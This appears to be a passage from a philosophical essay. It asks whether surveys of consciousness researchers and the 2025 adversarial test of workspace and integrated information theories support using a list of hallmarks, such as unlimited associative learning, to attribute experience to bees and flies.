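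The more recent survey, *A survey of views about infant consciousness* (Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers, 2026), collected answers from 247 people at two conferences in 2025, one of them on infants. Workspace theory again did well, with 39% finding it promising, more than any other theory. Higher-order theories got 22%. Workspace theory had also come first in *An Informal Internet Survey on the Current State of Consciousness Science*, which had 249 participants. Most theories had less support than in the survey by Francken and colleagues, but this may be because people now ticked boxes instead of rating every theory.

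People can also find a theory promising without believing it. In the 2025 survey, 15% found panpsychist theories promising, but only 5% said that some particles are conscious. So probably fewer people would accept what follows from workspace theory than find it promising.

The same survey asked which groups of living things have conscious members:

| Group | Share who said that some members are conscious |
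|---|---|
| Cats | 92% |
| Fish | 74% |
| Flies | 48% |
| Worms | 41% |
| Plants | 21% |

Among people at the association's meetings, the share who thought some worms were conscious rose from 26% in 2018–19 to 46% in 2025. Researchers seem to be attributing consciousness more widely, which suits Birch and colleagues, but their list may not be the main reason. They conjecture that fruit flies have UAL and that nematodes and segmented worms do not. If researchers were relying on UAL, far more of them should have chosen flies than worms, but 119 people chose flies and 102 chose worms. Most of those who think flies are conscious probably use a less demanding standard than UAL.

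One result is more favourable to lists. When asked for the best guides to consciousness in infants, 60% of respondents chose behavioural markers and 59% chose neural ones, while only 30% chose theories of consciousness. Researchers may therefore welcome a list of observable signs even when they reject the theories behind it, though they can use a sign as evidence without regarding it as sufficient.

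### The 2025 test of two leading theories

Birch and colleagues relied on the popularity of workspace theory, so evidence against it could weaken the case for agreement. In the experiment that Ferrante and colleagues published in *Nature*, proponents of workspace theory and integrated information theory agreed beforehand on what each theory predicted and what would count as failure. Neutral teams then showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, and recorded each person's brain activity with one of three methods.

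Workspace theorists predicted a burst of activity in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, when a picture appeared and another when it vanished. They expected both because each event changes what the person experiences. The first burst occurred, but none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes recorded both. Researchers could tell from prefrontal activity whether someone was looking at a face or an object, but not which face or object.

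Integrated information theorists predicted that certain visual areas would stay synchronised for as long as the person saw the picture, but the researchers found only brief synchrony. This failure is harder to interpret because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex.

The neutral researchers declined to give a verdict, and each side added its own interpretation to the paper. Scientific American called the result "effectively a draw". *Beyond Cortical Signatures* reports that workspace theorists have also published their own reading of the data. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes plans to test the same two theories in mice and non-human primates. So far, the experiment has given each side specific failures to explain, but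 the two sides still disagree.

It also provides little evidence about whether the list is sufficient. Everyone in the experiment clearly saw the pictures, and the researchers were testing whether the proposed brain processes are necessary for experience. If people experience a particular face without a prefrontal broadcast about it, the broadcast is not necessary, but it might still be sufficient. To challenge sufficiency, researchers would need a case in which the broadcast occurs without the experience.

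Ferrante and colleagues point out that theorists can also revise their claims about where in the brain these processes happen while keeping the central idea. Workspace theorists who did this would come closer to Birch and colleagues, whose list requires broadcast but not a prefrontal cortex, which bees and octopuses lack.

### What agreement is worth

Brown and colleagues say that even if most researchers accepted the list, this would not make it convincing. Their reason is that Birch and colleagues compiled it from features that are essential according to various theories, so many theorists will find something in it to like.

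But a better argument for compiling a list this way is that we don't need to know which theory is true. If one of the theories is true, and the list guarantees conditions that are sufficient for experience under that theory, then the list is sufficient. Suppose someone gives workspace theory a 30% chance of being true, recurrent processing theory 15%, Block's theory 10% and Merker's 5%, and treats them as incompatible. If the list guarantees sufficient conditions under all four, then on those estimates it has at least a 60% chance of being sufficient.

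This argument depends on the evidence for the theories, not on how many people accept them. It also depends on how we read the hallmarks, because a reading minimal enough for a bee to pass weakens the argument. If there is only a 50% chance that this minimal version of the list supplies what the true theory requires, these four theories contribute only 30 percentage points to the probability that the list suffices.

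Agreement can still be evidence, as when several doctors examine a patient separately and reach the same diagnosis. It is much weaker evidence if they all relied on the same blood test. Consciousness researchers mostly rely on the same kinds of experiments with people, so they could all overlook something that every person has and a bee lacks. Francken and colleagues say their own results should not be used as evidence in the science of consciousness. Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers give more modest reasons for surveys, such as checking writers' claims about expert opinion.

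Researchers may also accept the same sentence but mean different things by it. Mudrik and colleagues conclude that the leading theorists disagree more than they agree, even about what consciousness is. Lamme, one of those theorists, says the dispute over whether loops in the visual areas are enough for experience has become "almost a matter of taste", because the answer depends on which criterion people use to define consciousness.

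Three researchers might all accept that any living organism with the eight hallmarks is conscious, but for different reasons. A workspace theorist who thinks the first hallmark requires ignition across a large network may say that a bee lacks that hallmark, so the list doesn't apply to it. A biopsychist would say that the bee is conscious because it is alive, and an integrated information theorist would say that some part of it is conscious because of its feedback loops. The biopsychist and the integrated information theorist might not change their minds if the bee lost several hallmarks. The three researchers' agreement about the list therefore gives us almost no reason to think that the hallmarks make a bee conscious.

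### Did research on the origin of life need more?

Birch and colleagues can answer that they don't need complete agreement, since biologists study the origin of life without agreeing on what life is. Even people who doubt the list is sufficient could work on the questions UAL raises. A higher-order theorist, for example, could help date the origin of UAL and regard the result as part of the history of learning. Birch and colleagues also invite panpsychists and biopsychists to propose and defend a simpler marker.

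This defends the list as a way to organise research, but it gives less support to the claim that bees have experiences, because the disagreements about life are mostly about borderline cases. Biologists agree that a bacterium is alive and a molecule of sugar is not. They agreed about bacteria before Gánti wrote his list, so they could check the list against such cases. Birch and colleagues think there can be equally clear cases of consciousness. But they conjecture that fruit flies have all eight hallmarks, and only about half of the people surveyed in 2025 thought that any fly was conscious.
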